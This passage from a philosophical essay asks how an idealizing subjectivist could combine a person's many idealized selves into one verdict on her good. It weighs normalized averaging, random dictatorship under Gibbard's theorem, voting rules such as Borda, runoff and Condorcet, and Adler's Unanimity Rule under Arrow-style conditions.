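Their case for variance rests on a principle of *equal say*, that theories a person finds equally likely should have equal influence on her decisions. Range normalization can violate this badly. They imagine a woman who must lie to a murderer to save her family. She is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so even her slight confidence in the second theory means she must not lie. A theory that sorts most options into "fine" and "terrible" has too much influence, because it uses its whole range in almost every choice.

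They then define equal say precisely in two ways. A self who gives every life the same number has no influence on which life wins, so we can measure a self's influence by how far her utilities are from the nearest set of equal numbers. The ordinary geometrical distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal influence requires equal variance. If we instead use only the largest difference, the same argument supports range normalization. If we add the absolute differences without squaring them, it supports equalizing the average distance from the median.

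The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Here, a theory's power is how much a tiny increase in its weight would improve decisions by that theory's own standards. Only variance normalization gives all theories equal power, provided that the same scale is used to measure the improvement and to make the decisions. If power is instead defined as the chance of changing the decision, regardless of how much the change matters, a different method equalizes it.

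Two different arguments support variance, which is some evidence for it. But each could have supported something else, and MacAskill and colleagues concede that their geometrical measure of distance is not obviously correct. A collaborator on the project is less confident, and writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

Equal say may also be the wrong aim for idealized selves. Suppose one self is passionate about activism, while another is almost indifferent between the four lives but slightly prefers music. Variance normalization stretches the second self's faint preferences until they have the same spread as the first self's strong ones. Yet if she became completely indifferent, she would have no influence at all. MacAskill and colleagues note the complaint that it is possible to be unfair to a person but not to a theory. A hypothetical self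 seems closer to a theory, since she won't suffer if Mara ignores her.

### Averaging across a changing life

Pettigrew applies averaging to a person's actual past and present selves and her possible future ones. In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She now gives the police job a utility of 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her future self will give the police job 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α, the average utility is 3α + 10(1 − α) for the police job and 5 for conservation. She should therefore join the police if α is less than 5/7.

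He averages utilities rather than preferences because two groups with the same preferences may differ in how strongly they hold them. In one of his examples, three people give option *a* utilities of 10, 4 and 7, and option *b* utilities of 1, 5 and 3. Another three give *a* utilities of 5, 1 and 6, and *b* utilities of 4, 10 and 4. In both groups, the first and third people prefer *a* and the second prefers *b*, so a rule based only on preferences has to treat the groups alike. But *a* has the higher average in the first group, by 7 to 3, and *b* has the higher average in the second, by 6 to 4.

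Pettigrew argues for averaging in particular on the ground that a compromise should be no further from anyone's attitudes than it needs to be. Suppose three friends' utilities for cinema and darts are (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3). The proposal (6, 1) is a poor compromise because (6, 4) is closer to all three. Pettigrew shows that the proposals with this defect are exactly those that aren't weighted averages of the friends' utilities. His proof uses ordinary geometrical distance, which he derives from five further conditions. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the argument leaves the weights open, so it allows giving all the weight to one friend.

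Pettigrew needs a common scale too, and he bases it on what a person knows about how she has changed. Aneri may be sure that police work hasn't affected how much better chocolate ice cream is than vanilla. That would fix a common unit, but he also needs a common zero. Aneri's police self exists only if she joins the police, so adding 10 to that self's utilities would make joining look better and leave conservation unchanged. He therefore asks for more informative judgements. For instance, Aneri might judge that her utility for one outcome has risen by exactly the gap between her present utilities for two others. Two suitable judgements of this kind would fix both the unit and the zero.

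Mara's idealized selves are the same whichever life she chooses, so the simpler comparison that fails for Aneri would be enough for her. If idealization never changes how much better she thinks chocolate is than vanilla, that difference can serve as the common unit. But it is hard to know that it never changes. Aneri's police self can compare herself with who she used to be from memory, but a musical Mara can't do the same with the activist Mara, because she has never been her. The two could compare themselves indirectly, since both remember the actual Mara from before their reflection began. But a self who has spent years on justice may remember her old love of music as a passing enthusiasm, while one who has spent years on music may remember it as the centre of her life. They would then disagree about the actual Mara's scale, which the indirect comparison depends on.

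Pettigrew's weights are also harder to apply to idealized selves. Aneri might give a future self extra weight because that self will exist for a long time and have to do the job. None of Mara's idealized selves will ever exist, so their weights depend on how the theorist counts them.

### When the selves also disagree about the facts

So far, each self's utility for a life has been a single number. If a self is unsure what a life would bring, that number combines its beliefs with its values. Averaging the selves' beliefs and values separately can overturn a preference that all the selves share.

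In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni can either stay at home or see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Both assign staying at home a utility of 0. Maura assigns the biopic 3 and the drama −5, and Noni's utilities are the reverse. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each gives the trip an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, and both want to go. Their average belief is that the two kinds of film are equally likely, and their average utility for either kind is −1, so by these averages they should stay at home.

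Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that, under mild conditions, other ways of combining beliefs and utilities separately also violate unanimity. Maura and Noni could instead average the values they give to the trip as a whole. Both values are 1, so they would go. But Pettigrew cites a 1995 theorem by Mongin showing that, for many groups, no ranking that respects their unanimous preferences can come from a single set of beliefs and utilities, so any such ranking violates standard axioms of rational preference. This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

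Pettigrew is willing to give up unanimity when people agree for opposite reasons, as Maura and Noni do, because he thinks it is better to combine people's reasons than their conclusions. He compares them to two historians who have each found one of the two documents needed to prove a controversial theory. Each doubts that the other document exists, so both think the theory is probably false, even though the two documents together prove it.

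Pettigrew's approach has a further problem, which he credits to Matthias Hild. If we describe the outing only as "seeing *Washington*", both friends give it a utility of 1 and the average favours going. If we distinguish the biopic from the drama, the average favours staying at home. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change anyone's utilities.

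Fully informed selves would mostly avoid these problems. If Maura and Noni both knew the film was a biopic, Maura would want to go and Noni wouldn't, so there would be no unanimous preference to overturn. More generally, if all the selves assign the same probabilities, including to events that are a matter of chance, averaging their expected utilities gives the same result as taking the expectation of their average utility.

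Other kinds of idealization offer less protection. Selves who have only made their desires coherent may still disagree about how Mara's musical career would go. Even full information may not be enough if Sobel and Rosati are right to doubt that one judge can know what it is like to live every life. Mara's activist selves might then agree with her musical selves about some choice only because each group misunderstands what the other's life is like.

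### Incommensurable values and borrowed compromises

Someone might object that Mara's selves have no common scale, because a self who lives for justice and a self who lives for music have incommensurable values. This is more plausible for comparisons between selves than for comparisons within one. A first-group self cares about justice, music and teaching, and the gambles she would accept show how she trades them off. But we have no rate of exchange between her gains and another self's losses.

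MacAskill and colleagues point out that even if no such rate exists, a normalization may still be useful as a fair way to reach a decision. But an idealizing subjectivist wants to know what makes teaching better for Mara than music. If the answer depends on a unit chosen for fairness, then part of what makes a life good for her is a convention that none of her selves had any reason to adopt. That seems a real drawback, although it may be acceptable if the alternative is to say that nothing is better for her than anything else.

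The objection is stronger if some selves do not make trade-offs at all. One self might prefer activism to teaching but refuse to accept even the slightest risk of swindling to get it. Finite utilities cannot describe her, because they would always make a small enough risk worth taking. A theorist could approximate her attitude by assigning swindling a very large negative utility, but then she might dominate any average where swindling was a real possibility. MacAskill and colleagues offer normalization as a way to limit the influence of such extreme views, but it does so by reducing the importance of something she considers non-negotiable.

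Another objection is that the average may represent an outlook that no self holds. If we again remove Mara's third group, the remaining 75 selves give teaching an average of 65.3, activism 58 and music 57.3, so teaching wins although none of them ranks it first. Idealizing subjectivists respect the selves' opinions because the selves have reflected well. But no self reached the average by reflecting, and perhaps none would endorse it after reflection.

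Pettigrew has a partial answer. He considers two people with different degrees of confidence in a claim. Both have either the first person's degree of confidence or the second's, so that is a property they share. If a combined opinion had to have every property they share, it could never fall between their opinions. Similarly, all 75 selves rank either activism or music first, but requiring the combined ranking to do so too would assume without argument that compromise is unacceptable.

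The theorist also benefits from averaging opinions about lives and not the lives themselves. If Mara could be an activist in the mornings and a musician in the afternoons, and every self thought this a miserable life worth 15, its average would be 15. Teaching scores well because the selves who don't rank it first still think highly of it. But the subjectivist now has to say that a life is best for Mara because of how all the idealized Maras' wants combine, rather than because an idealized Mara would want it most. She also has to explain why that combination has authority over the actual Mara.

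Even if she can explain this, she still has to decide how much each group counts, which depends on its size as well as its scale. In an average, 40 selves whose numbers are five times as large have the same effect as 200 selves with ordinary numbers. Dividing each of the second group's paths in two made music the most popular first choice, but teaching still wins the average by 70.4 to 65.2. If we also stretch the second group's scale by a little over 25 per cent, music wins, and no choice that any of Mara's selves would make shows that we have stretched it too far.

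## Choosing one self at random

If Mara's selves have no common scale, a theorist could use *random dictatorship*, which means drawing one of the 100 selves, each with an equal chance, and recommending the life that self ranks first. The name comes from social choice theory, where a dictator is a voter who gets her first choice whatever the others want. Mara has a 40 per cent chance of being recommended activism, a 35 per cent chance of music and a 25 per cent chance of teaching. Swindling has no chance because no self ranks it first.

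The draw uses only each self's favourite, so it avoids the problems with averaging. Multiplying a self's utilities by 5 doesn't change the odds. Adding the life of a mercenary doesn't change them either, though it moved music ahead of teaching under range and variance normalization. If we split music into two lives, one in jazz and one playing Bach, they share music's 35 per cent. Each group's influence is proportional to its size, so a large group can't completely shut out a small one.

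### Gibbard's theorem

Voting theorists are interested in random dictatorship mainly because no voter can gain by lying. Averaging can reward lying. If all 40 selves in the first group reported a utility of 0 for both music and teaching, the averages would be 48.5 for activism, 45 for music and 46 for teaching, so they would get activism instead of teaching. Under random dictatorship, a self's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then she gets whatever she named, so she has no reason to name anything but her favourite.

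Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that few rules share this property. He considered every rule that turns the voters' rankings into probabilities for the options, assuming that nobody ranks two options equally. Such a rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ranking or can select only from a fixed pair of options.

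A rule might draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. This rule is strategy-proof, but it can select an option that every voter detests. Suppose a strategy-proof rule must also never select an option when every voter prefers some other one. With three or more options, the rule must then be a mixture of dictatorships, which draws one voter at random and selects that voter's favorite option. If it must also treat all selves alike, as Adler's Anonymity axiom requires, each self must have an equal chance of being drawn.

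Gibbard called the draw "unattractive", and he thought the theorem showed how much one has to give up to prevent manipulation. Reducing the role of chance doesn't help much. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barbera (1977) proved that a rule that leaves less to chance and respects unanimity is either manipulable or dictatorial.

Ties cause a further difficulty. If the self drawn likes two lives equally, as Railton thought an idealized self might, the method needs a tie-breaker, such as a second self. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no way of handling ties keeps the method both efficient and strategy-proof, even if the strategy-proofness requirement is considerably weakened.

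Protection against manipulation probably doesn't matter for idealized selves, who don't cast ballots. Mara's profile lists what they want, and they have no opportunity to misreport it. Manipulation could become a problem if the idealization procedure had the selves meet and state their preferences, knowing how the theorist would use those preferences. Strategy-proofness also ensures that a self never makes a life less likely to be chosen by moving it up her ranking, which is desirable even when no one can lie. But averaging has a similar property, so this is no special reason to prefer the draw.

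### Every self prefers teaching to the draw

The selves can evaluate the draw itself as a gamble. For a self in the first group, its expected utility is

0.40 × 100 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 70 = 64.5.

| Group | Expected utility of the draw | Utility of teaching for certain |
|---|---|---|
| First (40 selves) | 64.5 | 70 |
| Second (35 selves) | 54 | 60 |
| Third (25 selves) | 47 | 100 |

All 100 selves would rather Mara became a teacher than leave the choice to the draw. We can establish this without comparing one self's scale with another's, because each row uses only one group's scale. If we multiply the first group's numbers by 5, the draw is worth 322.5 to its selves and teaching is worth 350, so they still prefer teaching. We do need cardinal information, because rankings alone don't show whether teaching is good enough to beat the draw. If the first group gave teaching 60 instead of 70,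 the draw would be worth 62 to them and they would prefer it.

Economists call a judgment made before the draw *ex ante* and one made after it *ex post*. Ex post, the selves never all prefer another life to the one drawn. If the draw selects activism, 60 selves would have preferred teaching, but the 40 who favour activism are satisfied. Ex ante, teaching dominates the draw, because every self prefers it to the draw. A rule that never selects a dominated life can therefore still be a dominated way to choose.

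Gibbard proved that any draw that gives more than one voter a chance can produce a lottery that everyone would trade for the same alternative. Suppose one voter has probability *p* of being drawn. She gives option *x* a utility of 1, *z* 0, and *y* something in between. All the other voters give *z* 1, *x* 0, and *y* something in between. The draw is then worth *p* to her and 1 − *p* to each of the others. If *y* is worth more than *p* to her and more than 1 − *p* to them, they all prefer getting *y* for certain to the draw. So if a strategy-proof rule must also never produce such a lottery, and there are at least three options, one voter has to be an outright dictator.

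Mara's selves could get teaching from the draw if they all named it instead of their favourites. But any one self in the first group could then gain 0.3 points on her own scale by switching back to activism, which would move 1 per cent of the probability from teaching to activism. Other selves have similar incentives, so they would abandon the compromise unless they could make a binding agreement, perhaps with the draw as the fallback if they couldn't reach one.

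Unanimity about gambles can be misleading, as when Maura and Noni both wanted to see *Washington* because they had opposite beliefs about the film. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) distinguish agreement based on different tastes from agreement based on incompatible beliefs, where someone may be mistaken. They would give weight to a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. Mara's selves pass this test because they all know the odds of the draw and differ only in how much they value the lives it might produce.

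### Random value or a random decision

An idealizing subjectivist also has to explain what the draw settles. If it settles what is good for Mara, so that music becomes best for her when a musical self is drawn, then her good depends partly on something unrelated to her attitudes. On Carlsmith's definition, a life is valuable because an idealized Mara would value it. Activism, music and teaching each have an idealized Mara who would value them before the draw, and only the result of the draw distinguishes them afterward.

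It is also unclear when the draw takes place. People don't actually choose among their idealized selves at random, and presumably some things are good for them anyway. The theorist could appeal to the result that a draw would have had, but there may be no fact about that, just as there is no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. If there is no such fact, the original indeterminacy returns.

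The theorist could instead say that the draw only settles what Mara does. The theorist would then need a separate account of value, for example that one life is better for her than another only if every self prefers it. Swindling would be worse than the other three lives, which would be unranked among themselves, and the draw would help Mara act where the theory gave no ranking. This position is coherent, but it treats the disagreement about value as permanent.

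Drawing in proportion to numbers needs some defence even as a decision aid. Suppose that exactly one group were right about Mara's good and the percentages were her confidence in each. She would have a 40 per cent chance of being right if she chose activism, but only a 34.5 per cent chance (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²) if she used the draw. A subjectivist can reply that no group is right in that sense, but then the odds don't reflect each group's chance of being right either. Diamond's appeal to fairness doesn't help much, since none of the selves will live the life that is drawn.

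### One draw or many

Mara might draw one self for her whole life or a new one for each choice. With repeated draws, her choices can be inconsistent even though every self's ranking is consistent. Suppose she draws a new self for each of three choices. She chooses activism over teaching with probability 0.40, teaching over music with probability 0.65, and music over activism with probability 0.60. The chance that she makes all three choices, which form a circle, is 15.6 per cent, and the chance of the opposite circle is 8.4 per cent. So there is a 24 per cent chance that Mara's choices are circular, like the preferences of the woman comparing three cities.

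Such choices can lose a person money. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone who has no preference between A and B and may choose either. She swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for a slightly better version, and swaps that for A. She now has A again but is ten cents poorer, and she can repeat the cycle. They suggest that she might avoid this by committing to a plan or by taking account of her earlier choices. For Mara, this would mean keeping the self she has already drawn.

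Repeated draws could also give her a life that none of the selves would choose. If she draws once a year, there is only a 12.3 per cent chance that the first three selves come from the same group. She might spend a year at a conservatory, leave it for a campaign office, and then train as a teacher. Suppose every self gives a life of constant switching a utility of 15. That life is dominated, because every self prefers both music and teaching to it. A single draw can't produce a dominated life, because the self drawn ranks the result first, but a long series of draws probably would.

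If Mara draws one self for life, her choices are as coherent as the self she follows. But she needs to know when to draw, because idealizing her at 20 may produce different selves than idealizing her at 50. She also needs to know whether a bad surprise justifies a second draw. If she can redraw whenever she dislikes the result, her present dislikes mostly determine which self she follows.

### Tossing a coin between lives

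*Picking and Choosing* (Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes choosing an option because one prefers it from *picking* one when one is indifferent. For example, a shopper who wants a tin of soup picks one from a row of identical tins. The shopper can reasonably toss a coin, since no reason favours one tin over another.

Mara's lives don't seem to be tied in this way. If two options are exactly equally good, a small improvement to one should make it better than the other. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) discusses cases where this doesn't happen. Someone has no preference between A and B, and still has none when A gets slightly better. Hare notes that this may feel like "tortured ambivalence". If one life is better for Mara than another only when every self prefers it, activism and music fit this pattern, because the second and third groups still prefer music after activism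 gains one point on every self's scale.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person may gamble between such options. Bales and colleagues discuss a case of Hare's in which one coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. A second toss determines which box gets a dollar, and the chooser sees it go into the right-hand one. Hare leans towards the view that she must take that box, since each box has an even chance of containing A or B and only one has a dollar. He defends *prospectism*, the rule that an act is permissible if and only if it maximizes expected utility on some coherent completion of the person's preferences. Bales and colleagues think she may take either box, because they hold that an act is permissible if its outcome is no worse than any alternative's in every possible state of the world. Whichever box contains A, she would have no preference between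 the two boxes' contents.

Bales and colleagues' principle allows Mara's draw, because whichever life comes up, no other life is better for her by the unanimity standard. Prospectism forbids the draw if her selves' utilities supply the completions. Mara may then choose activism, music or teaching outright, because each is best on some self's scale, but she may not draw among them, because every self expects more from her own favourite than from the draw. Prospectism seems to give the better answer here, though it may seem strange to forbid a gamble when all of its possible results are permissible. Any authority the draw has comes from the selves, and they would all tell Mara to teach instead.

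It remains puzzling how teaching for certain could be better than the draw if teaching is not better than activism or music. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, defend *negative dominance*, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. They argue that negative dominance, combined with a weak requirement to respect ex ante unanimity and some modest assumptions, rules out many kinds of incomparable value.

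Their requirement is too weak to cover Mara's case directly. It applies when one lottery is unambiguously better for some people and equally good for the rest, whereas the draw offers the first group a 40 per cent chance of something they like more than teaching. But anyone who accepts the selves' unanimous advice while treating the three lives as unranked has to reject negative dominance. Keeping it also has a drawback, since Lederman shows that it conflicts with the standard Independence axiom when preferences are incomplete. Under that axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.

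Rejecting negative dominance seems reasonable in Mara's case. The first group dislikes the draw mainly because it might select music, and the second mainly because it might select activism. Teaching for certain protects both groups from the outcome they fear, even though no outcome of the draw is one that all her selves consider worse than teaching.

Even if the draw is rational, it may still be, as Horne complains, a frivolous way to choose a life. The philosopher Ruth Chang similarly argues that a life is profoundly arbitrary if the person living it has no more reason to take one path than another at each turn.

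One reply is that tossing a coin is frivolous when it replaces thought, but Mara's selves have already done all the thinking that idealization allows. Chance also shapes people's lives already, such as through which concert they happened to attend before they settled on their principles. And if Mara draws an activist self, she gets that self's reasons along with her verdict, so she can explain why activism is worth doing. But she can't explain why she became an activist and not a musician, except by mentioning the draw. This seems tolerable if every way of deciding eventually reaches a choice it can't give a reason for. A random draw is harder to accept when all her selves prefer some third life to leaving the matter to chance.

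### The pool, the odds and the unit of decision

Mara can't hold a draw until she knows which selves are in it. The choice of selves matters more for a draw than for an average, because a single eccentric self can determine the whole outcome. If one of the 100 selves ranked swindling first, Mara would have a 1 per cent chance of becoming a swindler, even if the other 99 ranked it last. A theorist could exclude such selves, but she would need a standard that doesn't just reject verdicts she dislikes.

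She also has to decide what a draw covers. One self might settle Mara's career while others settle where she lives and whether she has children, but then the verdicts may not fit together. The self who chooses music may have assumed that Mara would live in a city with an orchestra. Giving all the connected decisions to one self avoids this, but so many decisions are connected that one self could easily end up settling most of Mara's life.

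The odds and the unanimous preference for teaching both depend on how the theorist counts the selves. If she counts one self for each of the three groups, all three still prefer teaching to the draw. If she instead splits each of the second group's paths in two, the chance of music rises to 52 per cent, and the draw becomes worth 65.9 to that group. Teaching for certain is still worth 60 to them, so they would prefer the draw.

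## Voting among the selves

In a vote, each of Mara's 100 selves ranks the four lives, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a result. This does not require a common scale, as averaging does, or rely on chance, as a draw does. But the result depends on the rule, and three of the most familiar voting rules each select a different life for Mara.

*Plurality* selects the life with the most first choices, which is activism. A *runoff* holds a second vote between the two lives with the most first choices. Teaching drops out, the third group's 25 selves switch to music, and music beats activism by 60 to 40. The *Borda count* uses the whole ranking. With four lives, each self gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last. Teaching wins with 40 × 2 + 35 × 2 + 25 × 3 = 225 points.

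| Rule | Activism | Music | Teaching | Swindling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0 | Activism |
| Runoff (votes in the second round) | 40 | 60 | – | – | Music |
| Borda count (points) | 180 | 195 | 225 | 0 | Teaching |

The selves could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote too.

In head-to-head votes, teaching also beats activism by 60 to 40, music by 65 to 35 and swindling by 100 to 0. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other option head-to-head a *Condorcet winner*. Teaching still loses under plurality and the runoff because only 25 selves rank it first, although all the others rank it second.

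However, a ranking doesn't show how good a second choice is. Suppose the first group gave teaching 21 instead of 70, and the second gave it 11 instead of 60. All the rankings would stay the same, so teaching would still win the Borda count and every two-way vote. But three quarters of the selves would now consider it barely better than their third choice. Its average would fall to 37.25, well below activism and music, and both groups would prefer a random draw to teaching. Voting avoids comparing scales by discarding this information, which seems a real loss in Mara's case.

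The result of voting also depends on how the theorist counts the selves. Plurality, the runoff and the Borda count all choose music if she splits each of the second group's paths in two, but teaching if she splits the third group's paths instead. Averaging is a little more stable here, since teaching has the highest average either way.

### Majorities that form a circle

Mara is lucky that a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose she had only three selves, who all ranked swindling last and ranked the other lives as follows:

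| Self | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | Activism | Music | Teaching |
| Self 2 | Music | Teaching | Activism |
| Self 3 | Teaching | Activism | Music |

Two of the three selves prefer activism to music, two prefer music to teaching, and two prefer teaching to activism. Each life loses to one of the others, so majority voting between pairs selects none of them. Fishburn, a decision theorist, traces such cycles back to Condorcet's work of 1785. Plurality and the Borda count both produce a three-way tie. Mara could hold the votes one after another and keep the winner each time, but then whichever life entered last would win. If she started with activism against music, activism would win and then lose to teaching.

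The original 100 selves avoid a cycle because none of them ranks teaching below both activism and music. We can place the three lives on a line with teaching in the middle, and each self likes a life less the further it lies from that self's favourite in either direction. Social choice theorists call such profiles *single-peaked*. As Adler notes, majority voting on a single-peaked profile always gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and each has a complete ranking. But a person's idealized selves may not form a single-peaked profile.

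### Arrow's theorem and the selves of one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least two voters and three options, and that the voters' rankings and the collective ranking must all be complete and free of cycles. Arrow proved that no rule can then satisfy all four of these conditions:

- *Universal Domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
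- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter prefers x to y, x ranks above y.
- *Independence*: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- *Non-Dictatorship*: no single voter's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count violates Independence. If Mara's second group moves activism above teaching, teaching loses 35 points and falls to 190, behind music's 195, even though no self has changed how it ranks music against teaching.

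Arrow had societies in mind, and his conditions don't all suit a single person equally well. Levi (1982) reports that the economist James Buchanan accused Arrow of judging voting by whether it maximizes a social preference, as if society had preferences of its own. That objection has little force in Mara's case, because she is one person who has to act on the result, and a circular ranking could cost her money, as it did the woman who kept swapping plane tickets. Non-Dictatorship seems less compelling here than in politics, because hypothetical selves don't suffer if Mara ignores them. The condition is attractive mainly because no tie-breaker has given one self more authority than the rest.

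Universal Domain is harder to judge. Mara's selves all start from the same attitudes, so some profiles may be impossible for them. But a theory of her good should presumably also explain what would have been good for her if she had started with different attitudes, so it would have to cover many more profiles.

It might also seem odd to require a person's selves to be collectively consistent if individuals don't have consistent preferences. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

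A student would get this circular pattern by choosing whichever partner was better in two of the three respects. The first partner beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. The three qualities correspond to Condorcet's three voters. May concluded that utility theory can't describe many people's preferences even approximately. Fishburn goes further and argues that circular preferences can be reasonable, because they may reflect how someone really feels.

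An idealization procedure that requires coherence would presumably remove such circles from the preferences of each of Mara's selves. But the selves might break the same circle in different places, as with the three cities, and a vote among them could then bring back the actual Mara's circle even though each self is coherent.

Other writers apply collective choice to individuals directly. Binder asks when a person can form a consistent overall preference from her "plural identities", each with its own ranking. *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (Kavka 1991) questions the common view that it is. On that view, a person whose choices meet certain consistency axioms is maximizing expected utility on a single scale, so she has nothing to aggregate. May's 17 students don't fit this view, and neither does Mara before someone combines her selves' verdicts.

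Moreh (1993), in *Are There Internal Prisoner's Dilemmas?*, took up another part of Kavka's comparison. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by its own standards by defecting, whatever the others do, but when they all defect, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mara's selves came close to this with the random draw, where each had a reason to abandon the compromise they all preferred.

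### Adler's Unanimity Rule

Adler asks what follows if the collective ranking is allowed to be incomplete. His advisors, unlike Mara's selves, are different people, and their preferences concern what is morally better. He requires these preferences to be informed, rational and impartial, but lets an advisor find two options incomparable. He keeps Universal Domain, weak Pareto and Independence, and replaces Non-Dictatorship with the stronger Anonymity axiom. He also adds *intermediate Pareto*, under which x is at least as good as y if every advisor ranks x at least as high as y.

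The Pareto conditions follow from the theory itself, because if the advisors' preferences constitute the moral facts, the advisors can't all be wrong. Adler defends Independence by appeal to ordinary moral talk. Suppose a government is comparing a policy that makes people happier with one that gives them more freedom. It would be odd if the ranking of these two policies depended on whether the government was also considering a policy to improve people's health.

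Adler proves that only one rule meets all these conditions when there are more than two options. This rule, which he calls the *Unanimity Rule*, ranks x at least as high as y if and only if every advisor does. So x is better than y if at least one advisor prefers x and all the others rank it at least as high. If one advisor prefers x and another prefers y, then x and y are incomparable. John Weymark proved a closely related result in 1984.

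Mara's selves illustrate roughly why it holds. Suppose some rule lets 99 selves overrule the hundredth. By Anonymity, any 99 selves can do this. Now suppose a profile in which 98 selves rank activism above music and music above teaching. One of the remaining two ranks music first, then teaching, then activism, and the last ranks teaching first, then activism, then music.

Activism then beats music by 99 to 1, and music beats teaching by 99 to 1. A consistent ranking must therefore put activism above teaching, although only 98 selves prefer it. By Independence, the other comparisons can't matter, so 98 selves are enough to put activism above teaching. A similar argument shows that 98 are enough for every pair of lives. Repeating the argument shows that 97 selves are enough, then 96, and so on down to 50. But then two opposed groups of 50 would both have to get their way, which is impossible,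 so no number below 100 could have been enough at the start.

Treating disputed lives as equally good doesn't avoid this. If activism and music were equally good, a slightly improved musical life that every self preferred to the original would be better than activism. But the selves could still be divided between activism and the improved life exactly as before, so the rule would have to treat those two as equally good. The only remaining possibility is that disputed lives are incomparable.

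For Mara, this means that activism, music and teaching are each better than swindling, but none of them is better than another. The rule therefore supports the unanimity standard that a theorist might use to explain why a random draw is needed. It also has an advantage over every procedure considered so far because it doesn't depend on how many selves there are of each kind, so splitting the second group's paths doesn't change the result.

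The drawback of requiring unanimity is that one self can veto any comparison. If a theorist counted even one self that ranked swindling first, she would lose her only firm conclusion about Mara's good, so it matters a great deal which selves she counts.

An incomplete ranking can still guide choices over time. The essay *Why Subagents* describes a committee that agrees to a trade only if it makes no member worse off. If some members prefer pepperoni pizza and others prefer mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. Nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that leaves it with less than it started with. If Mara followed this policy, she would stay a musician or a teacher, whichever she already was. But the policy doesn't help her if she has started neither career, and it makes her past choices decisive even if she made them before anyone thought about idealization.

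### How much of Adler's argument applies to Mara

Adler's defence of the Pareto conditions carries over easily to idealized selves, because if Mara's selves determine what is good for her, they can't all be mistaken about it. Conditions such as Independence compare different profiles, so they seem to require us to recognize the same self in each one, and it is unclear what would make a self the same if Mara's reflection had gone differently. Anonymity solves this problem because it makes only the number of selves holding each ranking matter.

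Universal Domain is the condition a defender of voting might most plausibly reject. Adler grants that other rules become possible if some profiles cannot occur. Majority voting would satisfy his other conditions for a single choice if Mara's selves always had single-peaked preferences about it. He then adds *Across-Situation Ranking Consistency*, which requires two sets of options to receive the same collective ranking if the advisors rank them in the same pattern. If the advisors could rank some other set of four options in any pattern, the Unanimity Rule must apply to that set, and this condition extends the rule to Mara's career choice.

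That seems a serious drawback for Mara. Her selves' views about careers fit together well enough for a majority vote to work, but she can't use one because their votes on something else might form a cycle. Adler would reply that if value depends only on the pattern of preferences, the same pattern can't make teaching better in one case and incomparable in the other. To resist this, a subjectivist would have to say that what is good for Mara depends partly on which preferences her selves could have had but don't.

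Independence is easier to question. Adler suggests one argument against it, that the Unanimity Rule produces too much incomparability. If we find this result harder to believe than Independence, we can reasonably reject Independence. We could then keep the consistency condition and use the Borda count, which still needs only rankings. If we reject both, we can use the strength of the selves' preferences, which brings back averaging and its problem of scale.

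Adler gives a reason for using only rankings, but it applies less well to Mara. He thinks people say some things are morally better than others but don't talk about degrees of moral satisfaction, so it is unclear what a number for an advisor's moral preference would measure. He contrasts this with well-being, where such comparisons are normal. We readily say that curing Ron's headaches would do more for him than a bigger television. Mara's selves are considering what is good for her, so it seems natural to ask them how much better one life would be than another. But their answers still wouldn't be on a common scale.

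### The case for and against the Borda count

The fullest debate about the Borda count in a similar setting is about moral uncertainty. William MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) considers someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, when some of the theories only rank her options or have scales she can't compare. MacAskill proposes treating the theories as voters, weighting each by her confidence in it, and using the Borda count.

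One attraction of the Borda count is that it rewards options that many theories rank highly, whereas plurality counts only first choices. MacAskill also argues against rules that always select a Condorcet winner when there is one, because becoming more confident in a theory should not make the recommendation worse by that theory's standards. The Borda count never violates this principle, but with enough options, every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner sometimes does. The principle is also attractive for selves, since it would be strange if adding musical selves to Mara's profile gave her a life that musical selves liked less.

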